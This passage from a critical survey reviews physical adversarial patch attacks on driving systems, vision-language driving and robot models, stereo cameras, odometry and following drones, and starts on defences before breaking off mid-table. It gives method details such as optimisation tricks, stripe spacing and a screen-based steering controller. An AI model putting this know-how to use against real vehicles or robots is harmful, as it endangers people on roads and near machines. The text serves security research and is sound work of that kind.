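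Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two choices in how the attacks were optimised. Earlier attacks sampled the sign's size in pixels evenly across a range, but a car approaching at constant speed spends most of its time far away, when the sign looks small. The sign's width in pixels, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of frames at each width is proportional to 1/*s*². A camera therefore records twice as many frames while the sign grows from 20 to 40 pixels as while it grows from 40 to 80, but even sampling gives the second interval twice the weight of the first.

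Earlier attacks were also optimised for distances that cannot affect the outcome. Hiding the sign gains the attacker nothing once the car is within its braking distance. The redesigned attacks, which Wang and colleagues call SysAdv, sample sign sizes in proportion to 1/*s*², using only sizes that occur between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign.

| Detector | Speed | Runs past the stop line, original attack | Runs past the stop line, SysAdv |
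|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result needed an additional penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The car is more likely to stop at low speeds because its braking distance at 25 mph is only about 10 m, and the detectors are hard to fool that close to the sign. The average miss rate is a poor predictor of whether the car will stop. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph, even though its average miss rate was 62.3%, compared with 71.2% for the original attack on YOLOv2.

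Three of the study's own results limit how widely its sceptical headline conclusion applies. The first is that when the car braked more gently, at 3.4 m/s², violations occurred under the original FTE attack in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. However, the car needs 36 m to stop at that rate, and YOLOv5 detected the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m. The comparison doesn't include unaltered signs, so the patch may not have caused all of these violations.

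An older attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with an adversarial print, was also much more effective than the stop-sign attacks. It led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs across three detectors and three speeds, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. These figures also lack a comparison with an ordinary shirt.

Finally, the simulator deleted the sign from frames chosen independently at random. On a real road, neighbouring frames look alike, so both misses and detections come in longer runs. Trackers respond to these runs, so the real violation rate could be higher or lower than the simulated one.

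### Planners tested on recorded drives

Some newer driving systems have no separate tracker. A single network takes the camera images and returns a path, so one altered image can change the plan directly. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack on four such planners. Each planner has a fixed list of up to 16,384 possible paths. The network scores every path for the current scene, and the planner returns the highest-scoring one without separately checking for collisions. If a safe path scores 2.0 and a dangerous one 1.8, the attacker needs to shift the difference by only slightly more than 0.2 to make the planner choose the dangerous path.

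Choosing the path with the highest score gives the attacker no useful gradient, so during optimisation DERAIL replaces that choice with a weighted average of all the paths, in which higher scores get more weight. The attacker can then follow the gradient towards three kinds of bad driving: going straight ahead regardless of traffic, drifting sideways, and braking suddenly. Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a universal patch over random viewing changes and pasted it onto other vehicles in the image, where it covered half of a vehicle's bounding box.

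The evaluation used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The other traffic doesn't react to the planner's choice, so this kind of test measures bad plans and leaves out the later frames in which a car might recover.

On one recorded drive, the patch had an attack success rate of 100% against all four planners, but a patch with a random pattern also reached 100% against two of them. The collision rates for this drive are all multiples of one twelfth, so the drive probably contains only 12 scenes. In that case, the patch raised the number of scenes with a collision from one or two to three or four.

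The results over all the drives are more informative. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch made collisions ten times as frequent for DiffusionDrive but hardly affected GTRS-DP, whose planned paths often led to collisions even without one. The random patch again had an ASR of 42% to 55% but barely changed the collision rate, so ASR is a poor measure of danger in this study.

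The collision rate of "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract comes from a different attack, which adds faint noise to the whole front camera image. This noise caused GTRS-DP, the planner that the patch affected least in percentage points, to collide in 50.7% of scenes. An attacker would need access to the car's camera feed to add it.

### Driving models that reason in language

Other driving models describe the scene in words and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) attacks three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. The patches are placed where advertisements would normally go. In one scene, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and a nearby bus shelter displays a patch of one square metre. In another, the car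 drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier and passes a billboard with a patch of two square metres.

The attacker sees only the model's text. A separate language model converts this text and the attacker's desired answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the loss measures how far apart the two lists are. To estimate the gradient, the attack adds random noise to the patch in 20 directions, tries the opposite of each, and compares the losses. Over 150 rounds, it tests 6,000 versions of the patch. Fernandez and colleagues report 6,000 queries, but they averaged each test over five random views, which would make the total 30,000.

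With the patches in place, the models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. They made unsafe recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without a patch. At the crosswalk, the attacker's action was to accelerate. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 21% of frames, down from 92% without the patch. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames but recommended accelerating in 68%, so it did both in at least 16%. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, so a phrase such as "no pedestrian ahead" could count as a mention.

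The wrong recommendations lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row. The researchers took a frame every half second, so the errors lasted roughly three seconds, long enough to defeat a tracker that waits for a few consistent frames. However, they did not test the frames in between. The highway results are also puzzling, because seven such frames span about 70 m of road at 85 km/h, yet the paper describes the patches as ineffective beyond 30 m. Both can be true only if the car slowed down sharply.

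An attacker who puts up a billboard doesn't know which model a passing car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) therefore made a patch for each of the three models and tested it on the other two, with five trials per scene. At the crosswalk, patches succeeded in 72% to 84% of frames on the model they were made for and in 58% to 72% on the other models. On the highway, they succeeded in 62% to 74% of frames on the other models.

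The researchers attribute much of this to similarities between the models' vision encoders, the parts that process images. They group Dolphins and LeapVAD together and treat OmniDrive's encoder as different. But the LeapVAD patch worked about as well on OmniDrive (72.1%) as on LeapVAD itself (71.7%), and better than on Dolphins (65.2%), which doesn't fit that explanation.

In both studies, an attack succeeds if the model recommends the wrong action. Neither study gives a collision rate or shows where the car ended up, so they don't establish whether a wrong recommendation would lead to a wrong manoeuvre. A vehicle with a separate emergency braking system might stop for the pedestrian whatever the language model recommended.

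### Steering a car from the vehicle ahead

To control a car's whole route, an attacker has to influence it for minutes and correct errors on the way, which a printed patch can't do. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, instead mount a screen on the back of a vehicle driving about 12 m ahead of the target. Their system, JackZebra, stores five patches, each meant to make the following car steer in a different direction: 18 or 6 degrees left, straight ahead, or 6 or 18 degrees right.

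The patches have to keep working as the background changes. Sun and colleagues optimise each patch for difficult scenes, whereas expectation over transformation would optimise it for the average scene. They repeatedly adjust the patch to produce the steering they want. At regular intervals, they also alter the background and the car's navigation signals, within limits, to make that steering as unlikely as possible.

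On the road, JackZebra works as a feedback controller:

1. A rear camera detects the following car and estimates its distance and direction. GPS gives the lead vehicle's own position.
2. From these, the system calculates how far the following car is from the attacker's route, *l*, and how far its heading differs from the route's direction, Δθ.
3. It computes a steering correction, −*k*₁*l* − *k*₂Δθ, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are fixed constants.
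4. It displays the patch whose steering angle is closest to the correction. If the formula gives 7 degrees to the right, the screen shows the 6-degree patch.

To avoid constant flicker, the system changes patches only when the desired angle moves by more than about 4 degrees. At red lights and stop signs, it turns the screen off so the car behind stops as usual.

Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra in CARLA on two driving models, SimLingo and TCP. For each of 13 ordinary routes, they drew up three false routes, with one, two and three intersections. An attack counted as successful if the car came within 6 m of the attacker's destination in ten minutes. With each model, the attack succeeded on 34 of the 39 false routes, including 10 of the 13 with three intersections. The researchers attribute most failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights, other traffic and narrow roads.

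The hijacked cars mostly drove normally. They ran no red lights but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs, where they stopped behind the lead vehicle but not again at the line. The researchers repeated one route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and in three of them the attack failed to control the car for the whole route. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of these, and low sunlight changed its colours in the third.

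Sun and colleagues do not report runs with the same lead vehicle and a blank screen. Driving models may tend to follow a car in front, so the effect of the patches can't be separated from that of the vehicle carrying them. The attack also normally relies on the weights of the target model or a similar one. When the researchers used patches made for one version of TCP on two other versions, the car followed 79% to 100% of each of four false routes, but all three versions are closely related.

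The physical test provides better evidence that the patches themselves affect steering. A Donkey Car, a small hobby robot with a camera, followed another small vehicle with a phone screen on its back. The driving model ran on a server and had instructions to go straight. In the first of two indoor settings, the average steering angle was 1.4 degrees right without a patch, 20.5 degrees left with the left patch, 5.3 degrees left with the straight patch, and 13.1 degrees right with the right patch. In the second setting, the average with the right patch was 10 degrees right.

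These tests lasted less than 20 seconds and had no intersections or destinations, so they show that the attack can steer a physical vehicle but not that it can hijack its route. A road car is also heavier and much faster, and its camera sees far more than a small screen at close range.

### Stickers on the road surface

Researchers had used patches to steer a full-size car seven years earlier, without a screen. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests of a Tesla Model S running 2018 software in Autosteer, a mode that keeps the car in its lane. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line by placing patches around it. This removed the line from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice them.

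The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained its system on many broken and partly covered lines, which would make it good at recognising a lane from very little, so they tried to create a fake lane. In a digital image, three tiny squares on the ground were enough for the system to recognise a lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The system took the stickers for a continuation of the lane line on the car's right and steered the car towards the oncoming lane.

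The stickers made a production car detect a false lane line, and the car steered wrongly because its steering depended on lane recognition alone. Tencent Keen Security Lab noted that a system that recognised the oncoming lane could have ignored the false line. The lab's report describes one physical scene and gives no success rate.

Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. Tencent Keen Security Lab published that reply with its findings. Tesla's argument depends on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to the driverless cars that JackZebra is meant for, where a passenger may not know the route.

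*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) attacks lane centring more systematically. Its target is OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners can install in more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam. The attack places a patch on the road surface. As soon as the car drifts, the camera sees the patch from a new position and angle, so the design has to allow for that change. It also corrects for light, printers and camera colours, and an optional version uses several small pieces that an attacker could lay down quickly.

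The main evaluation ran the lane detection model from OpenPilot 0.7.0 on recordings of drives on open roads. The researchers attacked each recording twice, once to push the car left and once to push it right, for 80 scenarios in all. These cover far more situations than the single intersection in the Tesla test, but the driving is recorded.

### Traffic signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed limit signs, altered in ways that are hard for people to notice, consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in real driving. The researchers had no access to the car's model, and they described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

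A broader test five years later gave very different results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. The team includes all five people who wrote the 2023 simulator study. Each attack uses stickers meant to keep a sign from being detected. The researchers made one version of each attack against YOLOv5 and another against Faster R-CNN, and relied on these transferring to the cars' unknown models.

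On an empty rooftop car park, the researchers drove each car towards the signs three times per attack. An attack counted as successful if the car didn't show the sign to the driver when it should have. Without stickers, every car displayed the signs it supports in all three runs.

| Car | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the 25 mph sign | Remembers signs it has detected |
|---|---|---|---|
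| C1 | 0 of 6 | Not supported | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. In the original papers, the same attacks had fooled research models they weren't built for 51.6% of the time on average. Success on research models also didn't predict which attack would work on the cars. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed every time. The detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had the lowest, 18.9%, yet one variant hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs.

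### How remembered signs blunt an attack

One likely reason is that C2, C3 and C4 store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a missing object within about three seconds. Wang and colleagues found this by showing each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. These three cars behaved as if the sign were still there.

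With this kind of memory, a hiding attack can fail if it lapses even briefly. Suppose a car approaches a sign through five stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect and store the sign, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of hiding the sign in each. The attack hides the sign in all five with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist. If the false sign has the same 50% chance of appearing in each stretch, it appears at least once, and stays in memory, with a probability of about 97%.

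When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to earlier attacks, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. They also reassessed a technique that optimises separate parts of a poster for near and far views. Under the older measure, which averages over distances, the technique raised the success rate of a false stop sign by 22 percentage points. With memory taken into account, a poster made without it already succeeded 98.2% of the time, so the technique could add almost nothing. The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars, although their analysis suggests that such signs are the greater threat.

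Memory explains only part of the results on real cars. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, probably because the stickers did not transfer to its model at all. Two attacks on C2 succeeded despite its memory.

The test conditions also made it easier for the cars to detect the sign. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, so a car took 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. At 20 frames per second, it would have had about 450 chances to detect the sign, compared with 64 at 35 mph. With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The failures are convincing mainly because many occurred across different cars.

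Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and the researchers tested only one model from each of four. The two successful attacks are just as hard to generalise, but they show that production cars are not immune. Both used methods published years earlier, with stickers computed against other vision models, and worked on a car from a best-selling brand. The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers.

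Even in these tests, the measured error was a missing symbol on the dashboard rather than a wrong manoeuvre. Of the production cars in these studies, only the Tesla at the intersection changed course. None of the studies reports malicious use of a patch against a vehicle on a public road. Tesla said in its 2019 reply that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent Keen Security Lab's report.

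## Robots and drones

How long a patch's effect lasts depends on what a machine computes from its camera images. A drone that works out its position by adding up its own movements carries every error forward, even after the patch has left its view. A stereo camera measures distance from each new pair of images, so its errors stop when the pattern leaves its view, though the machine may already have braked or swerved. A robot arm with a learned action model keeps choosing new movements and can sometimes recover from a bad one. An attack may make a drone that follows a person fly towards the pattern, which gives the drone's camera a better view of it.

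### Odometry: errors that add up

For each pair of successive frames, visual odometry estimates the camera's shift and rotation, which the software stores together in a matrix M. Multiplying the matrices in order gives the camera's position relative to its starting point. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, designed a patch to maximise the error in that final position:

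deviation = ‖ position(M̂₁M̂₂…M̂ₗ) − position(M₁M₂…Mₗ) ‖₂

The hats mark the model's estimates, and *l* is the number of movements.

Small rotation errors do the most damage over a long path. Suppose a drone flies straight ahead at 5 m/s with a 30-frame-per-second camera, and the model adds a false left turn of half a degree per frame. The estimated position is off by about 0.65 m after 5 m and about 2.6 m after 10 m, because each false turn changes the estimated direction of every later movement. A false sideways shift of 1 cm per frame would add up to only 0.6 m over the same 10 m. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so the attacker needs a pattern that biases the estimates the same way from frame to frame.

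Nemcovsky and colleagues ran PGD with full access to TartanVO, a neural network for odometry. They placed a 30 m square patch on the side of a building in a rendered city, like a large advertisement, and started the simulated drone about 50 m away. For every frame, they rendered an all-black and an all-white version of the patch to find the darkest and brightest values each pixel could take in that light. If those values were 0.1 and 0.7, a patch value of 0.5 would appear as 0.4.

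The table gives the deviation after 10 m as a share of the distance flown.

| Patch | Share of the image | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% |
| Made for the path it was tested on | 22.2% | 103% |
| Universal, tested on its training paths | 22.2% | 80% |
| Universal, tested on new paths | 22.2% | 61% |
| Universal, smaller, new paths | 10.2% | 48% |
| Universal, smallest, new paths | 7.5% | 31% |

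Random patterns, including shuffled versions of the universal patch, caused slightly less deviation than no patch at all, so the effect comes from the pattern's structure. The effect also depends heavily on the patch's size. The smallest patch, though almost 19 m square, added only five percentage points.

In these tests, the drone's path was fixed in advance. Nemcovsky and colleagues also ran a closed-loop simulation, in which a simple navigation program steered the drone using its estimated position. After 45 m, the deviation was 71% with the best universal patch and about 63% without one. The patch added roughly 3 m to an error that already exceeded 28 m. A drone with that much drift could not navigate by this model even without a patch, so the test provides little evidence about how a patch would affect a working system.

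To get real images, the researchers flew a small drone indoors and recorded its true movements with a motion capture system. They digitally inserted the patch into the footage, on a screen that filled 8.8% of the view. Over flights of about 1.56 m, a universal patch raised the deviation on new paths from about 15% to 19%, or by 6 to 7 cm. A patch made for a single path raised it to 34%. The researchers did not use the altered images to steer the drone, nor did they put a printed patch in front of its camera.

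The researchers fixed the patch's position in advance and expected that optimising the position would strengthen the attack. *Patch adversarial attacks with optimized location*, a Technion student project supervised by Nemcovsky, aimed to optimise position and content together. PGDTrim later addressed the same problem for several patches. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori attacked feature-based odometry, which follows distinctive points from frame to frame. They chose vulnerable places in a simulated scene, moved the pattern's content steadily in one direction, and reported serious deviations. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues extended patch attacks to visual SLAM, which builds a map while it estimates the camera's position, so an error can also corrupt the map.

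### Stereo depth: matching the wrong stripe

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and measures distance much as a pair of eyes does. A simple matching algorithm works like this:

1. Take a small window of pixels from the left image.
2. Slide it along the same row of the right image and measure the difference at each shift.
3. Keep the shift with the smallest difference, called the disparity.
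4. Calculate the distance as *f* × *B* / *d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the lenses and *d* is the disparity.

Repeating stripes break step 3 because a window that matches one stripe also matches its neighbours. For example, if a hypothetical camera with *f* = 1,000 pixels and *B* = 0.1 m faces an obstacle 8 m away, the true disparity is 12.5 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 3.6 cm on the obstacle repeat every 4.5 pixels in the image, so the pattern also lines up at shifts of 8 and 17 pixels.

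| Shift tested | How well the stripes line up | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | Exactly | 12.5 m |
| 12 or 13 pixels | Half a pixel off | 8.3 m or 7.7 m |
| 17 pixels | Exactly | 5.9 m |

An algorithm that tests only whole-pixel shifts finds a better match at either wrong distance than at the right one. Disparity and stripe width in pixels are both inversely proportional to distance, so a match off by one stripe gives the same percentage error at any distance, here 56% too far or 26% too close. The best match can still change as the vehicle moves, because it depends on fractions of a pixel.

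Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the weakness to pixel sampling and the calibration that aligns the two images. They could finely control the error by choosing the pattern, without machine learning. They made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. They also tested the Intel RealSense D435 camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar. The neural networks were similarly vulnerable.

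*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a real-vehicle test in which Bhupathiraju and colleagues projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system placed part of the car too close. Half a second of this error was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h in CARLA simulations. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. An obstacle that appears 20 m too far away could be even more dangerous, but the road result the researchers highlight is braking for an obstacle that seemed too close.

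*DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier mismatching attack on stereo cameras, used strong lights to make depth algorithms match two different light sources as one object and report an obstacle that was not there. Striped patterns, such as a fence or any other row of evenly spaced objects, can cause the same error without an attacker.

### Whether stripes make optimised patches unnecessary

Plain repetition does not fool every stereo system. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) put a small patch with a repeating texture into street scenes and tested RAFT-Stereo, a neural network not among the models in "Illusion of Depth". At a true distance of 7 m, the network estimated 7.1 m. Adding regular horizontal gaps between the repeats barely changed the estimate, to 7.2 m, but vertical gaps raised it to 12.7 m and a grid of both raised it to 14.1 m.

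The gaps worked poorly at close range, where an error matters most, so Xing and colleagues optimised the pattern for a sheet of 0.89 by 1.26 m at a distance of 5 m. They computed a small tile that, when repeated across the sheet, would push the disparity towards zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance. Two penalties pushed the tile towards solid areas of black and white, so the optimisation produced its own bars and gaps. The printed patch also fooled an Intel RealSense camera.

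The two studies seem to disagree about the RealSense camera. Xing and colleagues found that an older patch of repeated textures failed on one, while Bhupathiraju and colleagues successfully attacked one using simple patterns. The most likely explanation is that Bhupathiraju and colleagues spaced their patterns to exploit the camera's sampling, while the older attack repeated a texture without regard to it. The studies may also have used different RealSense models.

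In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) describe PatchHunter, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to search through structured patterns instead of adjusting each pixel. On recorded street scenes, it was more effective than attacks that optimise pixels, and it transferred better to unseen models. They also tested it on vehicles with industrial stereo cameras. In poor light, it left more than 40% of the measured pixels with a badly wrong disparity, while the pixel-level attacks had almost no effect.

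Gradients are helpful but not necessary for attacking stereo cameras. An attacker gains more from knowing the geometry of stereo matching than from access to the network's parameters, although optimisation still helps against newer networks at close range. A safety test that used only optimised patches could also miss fences, the most ordinary cause of failure.

### Robots that follow instructions

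A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns the robot's next movement. For a robot arm, that movement is usually seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Researchers who attack these models mostly count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) was the first systematic study of such attacks, and it assumed white-box access. One of its attacks pushes each movement value as far as possible from the correct one. If the value can range from −1 to 1 and should be 0.3, the attack aims for −1. Like DERAIL, this attack replaces the model's choice among discrete values with a weighted average. Two other attacks disrupt the direction of the hand's movement or force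 a particular trajectory.

Later white-box attacks from 2025 include FreezeVLA, which makes a robot stop acting, and ADVLA, which changes scattered parts of the image that the model attends to. These attacks need the robot model's parameters, which a manufacturer can keep secret. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) showed how to attack a robot model without its parameters by exploiting the public vision-language model it was built from. Developers usually build a robot model by training a public model further on robot data. This extra training is small compared with the original training, so the robot model may keep the public model's weaknesses.

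The attacker optimises the patch using only the public ancestor of the robot's model. This ancestor divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid and describes each cell with a list of numbers. For the first 300 steps, the attacker optimises the patch to change these descriptions across the whole grid, including cells the patch does not cover. Once the descriptions differ enough from the originals, the attacker adds a second loss that suppresses information about the object, its attributes and its location in the model's middle layers. Using both losses from the start weakened the attack. On one set of tasks, the robot succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 39.0% when the second loss was added later.

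The patch measures 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or 5% of the view. Each training update uses eight views, and the patch appears in each at a new random position, with random rotation, shear and lighting. In testing, Pang and colleagues chose a random position for each attempt and kept the patch there throughout. They pasted it over the finished camera image, so the robot's arm could never hide it.

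The tests used LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. Each task was attempted 50 times, for 2,000 attempts in total. OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from the public model Prismatic-7B, while π0.5 descends from PaliGemma-3B. The table gives the average share of attempts in which the robot completed its task. Each optimised patch was computed on the ancestor of the model it was used against.

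| Robot model | No patch | Grey square | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.8% | 48.2% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | 93.1% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

The grey square accounts for more than half of the drop on OpenVLA and about 40% of it on UniVLA. Optimised content lowered the success rate by a further 15 points on OpenVLA and 28 on UniVLA. This further drop comes from the ancestor, since patches from PaliGemma-3B, which is not OpenVLA's ancestor, were no more effective on OpenVLA than the grey square. Patches from LLaVA-1.5, which shares a language model with OpenVLA but has a different image encoder, fell in between at 43.8%.

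The attacker does not need to know the robot's tasks. Patches trained on photographs of real robots worked about as well in the simulator as patches trained on the simulator's own images. The optimised patch changed individual movements only slightly more than random noise did, but on the tasks that depend on an object's location, OpenVLA succeeded 39.0% of the time with the patch and 66.2% with noise. Small errors may add up over an attempt, or a few critical movements may decide the outcome.

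Pang and colleagues give two reasons why π0.5 resisted. Its developers changed much of the model it was built from during training, and it refines each planned movement over many steps, which may smooth out disturbances. But π0.5 also lost only about two points to a plain grey square, and its ancestry can't explain that. It uses a second camera on the robot's hand, and although the researchers put a patch in both views, the patches may rarely have hidden the same information. Even a white-box patch made for OpenVLA lowered π0.5's success rate only to 82.9%.

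None of these tests used a physical robot, but Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on real robots in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They report that it significantly lowered success rates both there and in simulation. Their attacker sees only the start of the robot's movement, uses the model's attention maps to place the patch, and keeps the same patch for the rest of the task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack meant to make the robot perform an action the attacker chooses. This is more dangerous than making the robot fail its task, because an attacker who can direct a robot may make it hit a person. The attack uses natural-looking patches, and one version needs only the actions that the model returns.

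### Drones that follow a person

Many consumer drones can follow and film a person. A tracker draws a box around the person in each frame, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this rule with a printed umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the pattern makes the tracker draw a small box inside the umbrella. The drone then flies closer, as if the person had moved away.

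If the umbrella looks as tall as the person and the tracker's box covers half the umbrella's height, a drone that was 10 m away moves closer until the box is back to its original height, at 5 m. It stops there unless the box covers an even smaller part of the umbrella at close range. The drone comes as close as 0.5 m only if the box shrinks to a twentieth of the umbrella's height.

Xie and colleagues therefore render the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances, with random angles and lighting, and optimise the pattern for all the distances together. The resulting pattern has nested details that take effect as the drone approaches. However, they confuse height with area in their formula for the stopping distance. They claim that a box with half the area halves the distance, but such a box is still 71% as tall, so the drone would stop at 71% of its original distance.

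The researchers tested the umbrella on four open-source trackers, with full access to each. In edited videos, they measured how often the tracker confidently drew a small enough box inside the umbrella, averaged over a range of thresholds. The full method scored 53.6%. An ordinary photograph of the person, printed at its best size, scored 36.0%, so a simple decoy achieves much of the effect. The optimised pattern had a larger advantage when both the person and the place were new, scoring 34.0% compared with 12.6% for the photograph.

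For the physical test, Xie and colleagues built their own drone but did not fly it. An operator carried it forwards from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m until the box returned to its original size. They report that the drone always came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, but some trials started within that range, so the results for reaching 0.5 m are more informative. Patterns optimised for a series of distances brought the drone within 0.5 m in every trial with the two trackers tested, while patterns without this step never did. The tests used the same person and place as the training videos.

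The step that makes a collision possible also makes the pattern more specific to one tracker. On trackers the attacker had not trained on, the score was 4.0% with this step and 13.1% without it. Even so, Xie and colleagues report that their umbrellas pulled three commercial drones (the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1) closer without access to the drones' software. Their demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed. In one flight, the Mini 4 Pro's tracker locked onto a small part of the umbrella, and the drone moved forwards at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s.

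Police use such drones for surveillance, but stalkers can use them too. Xie and colleagues note that a stalking victim could use the umbrella to capture the drone and identify its pilot.

### Knowledge, size and consequences

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Size in view | Test setting | Consequence measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odometry patch, Nemcovsky and colleagues | The full model | 22.2% in simulation, 8.8% in real footage | Rendered city, and drone footage with the patch added digitally | Wrong position estimates, and a wrong path in simulation |
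| Stereo patterns, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | How stereo matching works, but no network parameters | Part of a car's rear in the road test | Two commercial cameras, a real vehicle and CARLA | Obstacles at the wrong distance, emergency braking |
| Robot-arm patch, Pang and colleagues | The public ancestor model | 5% | Simulated arm, with the patch pasted onto the image | Failed tasks |
| Umbrella, Xie and colleagues | The full tracker, or nothing about the commercial drones' software | An umbrella that covers at least the person's upper body | Drone carried by hand, and three commercial drones in flight | Drones pulled within reach, captured or crashed |

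The attacks with the most serious consequences here did not need white-box access. The stereo patterns and the umbrella had the clearest effects on real machines, and both worked on commercial products whose software the attackers could not inspect. Each exploits a simple rule that many products share. The stereo patterns exploit the rule of accepting the best-matching shift, and the umbrella exploits the rule of keeping a box the same size. The odometry and robot-arm patches depend more on the details of one network or closely related ones, and their effects shrank or vanished when the patch was made smaller or the network changed.

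## Defences and the attacker each one assumes

Every defence assumes a particular attacker. Training a model against scattered-pixel attacks gives it much weaker protection against a sticker, and a proof of robustness to one sticker no longer applies if the attacker cuts the sticker into pieces. Any report of a robustness figure therefore needs to state how many pixels or patches the attacker may use, the size and shape of the patches, and whether the attacker knows about the defence.

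### Training against scattered pixels

Zhong and Liu train two kinds of model adversarially, using Sparse-PGD to attack the training images. The first, sAT, learns from the attacked images. The second, sTRADES, follows an older method called TRADES and learns from clean images, with a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked copy.

Training has to attack every image many times over, so Zhong and Liu cut Sparse-PGD from 10,000 steps to 20 and made three other changes:

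- Each batch uses either the projected or the unprojected gradient, chosen at random, because running both would double the cost.
- The attack may change more pixels in training than in testing. The CIFAR-10 models trained against 120 changed pixels and faced 20 in the tests.
- The attack redraws its pixel scores after ten steps without a change in the mask, where the full version waits for three. With only 20 steps, frequent restarts would leave too little time to improve any one choice of pixels.

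The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 pixels. The last column is the combined test, sparse-AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
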